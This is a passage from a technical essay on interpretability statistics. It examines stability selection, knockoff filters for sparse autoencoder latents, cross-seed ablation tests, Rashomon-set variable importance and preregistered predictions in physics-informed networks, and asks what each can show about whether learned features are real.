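Stability selection can also discard something real. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) simulated data in which a hidden variable strongly affects the outcome. The data contain ten noisy measurements of that variable, each correlated with it at 0.9, ten weaker relevant variables, and 80 irrelevant ones.

Once the lasso has picked one of the ten measurements, the others add little to the prediction. The one it picks varies between subsamples, so each is picked in about a tenth of them. In one simulated dataset, many weaker variables ranked above all ten measurements, although any one of the ten would have predicted the outcome better than any weaker variable.

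As a remedy, Faletto and Bien count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group, then use a weighted average of the members as the predictor. This requires knowing or estimating the groups. It also supports a claim only about the group, because how often the lasso selects each member is not evidence of which member is the right one.

An atom that rarely reappears under a new seed may be like one of the ten measurements. The region containing the word-fragment atoms was much more consistent across the GPT-2 runs than the atoms themselves. A low recurrence count is therefore weak evidence that nothing real is there.

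### Fake copies of latents

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a link to some label will find a few that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, estimates how many by adding a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies should have the same correlations as the originals but no information of their own about the label. For a single latent x with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula is

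copy = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) · u

Here u is fresh random noise, and s sets how much the copy differs from the original. The copy has variance 1, like the original. For many latents, the formula also uses the correlations between them, so that each copy is correlated with the other latents in the same way as its original.

Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. An L1-penalised classifier then used these latents and a copy of each to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. Each latent's score W is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its copy's coefficient.

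If a latent adds nothing about the label, swapping it with its copy makes no difference, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t got there by luck. The procedure chooses the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

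This rule keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections, at or below 10%. Because the bound applies to an expected share, it does not justify reporting that at most 10% of these particular 129 selections are false, as Enkhbayar suggests a researcher could. The guarantee also requires the copies to follow the same joint distribution as the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is only approximate.

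"Real" in the title means that a latent gives information about the sentiment label that the other latents don't. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for French text or for commas could be a true feature of Pythia and be unrelated to whether a review is positive. A latent that detects the word "terrible" would probably pass even in an SAE trained on a network with random weights, because it could detect the word from the input alone. Passing also does not show that Pythia uses the latent.

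### Removing a latent in two SAEs

Interventions test more directly whether the model uses a latent. If ablating the latent, meaning removing its contribution, substantially changes the model's output, then the latent's direction matters to the computation. The latent may still not be a natural unit, since the tilted atoms described earlier have large effects when ablated only because they normally cancel each other.

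A pair of matching latents from two seeds passes Li's output test if removing either one changes the output in nearly the same way, with an error of at most 0.25. Li applied the test to two twelve-layer image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each setting used five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs, built from 640 sampled latents.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
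|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

The two DINOv2 rows differ in dictionary size as well as layer. Li developed the test on an earlier layer 11 run with 6,144 latents, in which 41% of pairs passed. Depth may not explain the rest of the gap, because the layer 6 SAEs were hardly sparse, and Lim and colleagues found that agreement between seeds collapsed under similar conditions.

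A pair can meet the usual threshold for matching atoms and still fail. Every pair that passed had a similarity above 0.7 for both its atoms and its encoder directions. But of the pairs that met this condition, 41% failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 21% in SigLIP and 11% at layer 11 of DINOv2. Li also copied each SAE, keeping the atoms unchanged but shuffling the encoder directions among the latents. All 640 pairs then failed, even though their matched atoms were identical.

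Stricter thresholds are much more accurate. Li fitted them on the development run, which gave 0.96 for atoms and 0.71 for encoder directions, and this rule misclassified only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Most of its mistakes were rejections of pairs that passed the output test. A second rule compares what the two latents add to the layer, including when and how strongly they are active, and it misclassified 23 to 34 pairs. Neither rule fully replaces the output test. For one pair, the error between the contributions at the layer was 0.18, well within the limit of 0.25, but the error between the effects on the output was 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

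Some pairs might fail because the second SAE splits the first one's latent into several. To test this, Li replaced the match with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the three settings, so such splitting explains few of the failures.

If a latent passes in all four other SAEs, the effect of removing it is probably not peculiar to one seed. But all five SAEs shared the same penalty, size and training images. A merged atom for "animal" and "dog" would also pass if all five had learned it.

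### Whether every good model needs the variable

Varying the random seed explores only a small part of the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring a variable's importance across the whole set by scrambling its values and recording how much each model's loss rises. If the smallest rise is well above zero, every good model relies on the variable. If only the largest rise is well above zero, some good models rely on the variable and others barely use it.

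In the credit data, the measure of revolving debt would fail this test, because the additive risk model did equally well without it.

For some simple models, including sparse decision trees, programs can now list every good model, often within minutes. The Rashomon Importance Distribution method resamples the data many times, finds all the good models for each sample, and records how important each variable is in each model. According to Rudin and colleagues, it recovers the variables behind complex simulated data more accurately than other approaches.

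Some disagreement between good models comes from too little data. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several of the best-performing models on each of five datasets and compared how much each input contributed to each model's predictions. These contributions varied widely between models with fewer than 128 samples and gradually converged with more data.

But even a variable that every good model needs may be the wrong one. In the outbreak example, a model that uses only the water test is wrong in 10% of districts. If "good" means an error below 10%, every good model relies on smell. If errors of 10% are allowed, the water-only model also counts as good, and smell is no longer essential. The conclusion depends on the error threshold the researcher chooses, and the data don't determine that threshold.

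Searching among neural networks that perform a task well can show that a variable is dispensable, but it cannot prove that the variable is necessary, because nobody can list all such networks. For a bottleneck, the direct way to search is to remove the surviving branch from the candidates and train again. If accuracy does not drop, the task did not require that branch.

### Predictions written down in advance

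*PhysSAE* studies networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, such as Burgers' equation for a flow that forms a shock. The claim was that such a network represents the separate terms of its equation, including the advection term, for how the flow carries a quantity along, and the diffusion term, for how the quantity spreads out. Researchers who adjust an analysis while looking at the results can find a pattern in almost anything, so *PhysSAE* tested its main claims on equations that had played no part in developing them.

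Before training networks on three new equations, the researchers stored a timestamped record of five predictions, with thresholds and scoring code. They compared these networks with five untrained ones and 18 that had learned different equations. The first prediction was that a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units would recover each term much better in the new networks than in the comparison networks. The researchers also predicted that recovery would improve with depth, that individual SAE atoms would follow the terms, and that the size of the solution would not stand out, because any network can easily represent it.

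All five predictions held, and 23 of 24 individual items passed. For the diffusion term of Burgers' equation, the weighted sum had an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.15 at the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. The advection results are less impressive because a simple formula in position, time and the network's output recovered 81% to 96% of the variance in those terms.

The researchers chose solutions whose sharp features form or spread over time, which made this a real test. In a wave that travels without changing shape, the slope at any point depends only on the height there, so a network that represented only height would seem to represent slope as well. A prediction on new data is weak evidence for an explanation if the rival explanation predicts the same thing; smell, for example, would also have predicted outbreaks in a new set of foul districts.

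The evidence is weaker for single atoms than for whole layers. In the same Burgers test, the atom that best followed the diffusion term had a correlation of 0.68 with it, so it explained under half of the variance. The comparison networks reached 0.52. The atoms' directions hardly agreed between seeds, with an average similarity of 0.27 against 0.255 for random dictionaries. Their activations agreed much better. Each atom had a counterpart in another seed whose activations across space and time correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. But the correlation was just as high in networks that had failed to solve their equation, which makes this agreement less reassuring.

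Ablations gave the atoms some further support. When the researchers removed atoms that followed a chosen quantity, 48% to 49% of the resulting change in the solution fell in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest. For other atoms with the same overall effect on the solution, the share was 21% to 26%. The researchers had also predicted that removing the atoms that followed the quantity would make the network violate its equation more than removing the others, but this held only weakly for one equation and was reversed for another. They do not claim that the atoms are physical variables, and they say an independent team should repeat the test because they wrote the predictions themselves.

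### What a non-unique description is good for

The best defence of the modest reading is that many uses do not require a unique solution. A navigator can use any map projection, and a physicist can read a force law from message components that mix the x and y directions. Someone who only wants to predict an outcome can use any one of Faletto and Bien's ten measurements. Rudin and colleagues see having many good models as an advantage, because a user can search them for one that is fairer, or that agrees with what experts already know, without losing accuracy.

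The same holds for editing a model. If removing a latent stops an unwanted behaviour and tests find no serious side effects, the edit has worked, even if another seed would have produced a different latent. Li's output test matters only if someone wants to transfer the edit to another SAE.

The strongest evidence may come from finding errors, because a researcher can check each suspected error directly. One of the *PhysSAE* networks had failed to solve an equation for a fast-moving wave. An atom in that network had a correlation of 0.96 with the coordinate that moves with the wave, which looked like success. After the researchers accounted for time, the correlation fell to −0.04, so the atom was only tracking time. In TetrisCNN, the bottleneck let physicists notice that the Ising network was detecting a change that came before the antiferromagnetic transition. Neither discovery required the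 selected units to be the only possible ones.

Other uses need more evidence. Prediction under changed conditions needs a variable that stays related to the outcome even when the variables that usually occur with it do not, and smell fails that test once someone perfumes the air. A claim about how many variables govern a system needs evidence that the count isn't simply set by the penalty strength, as it was in the Kondo study. Reusing a latent's label or an edit in a second SAE requires a test like Li's.

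Claiming that a model lacks a feature requires the most evidence. Finding a latent for a misleading cue gives a researcher something to investigate, but failing to find one in a single SAE does not show that the model ignores the cue. A researcher who happened to train the SAE that lacked Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court latent could have concluded that the language model had no such feature.
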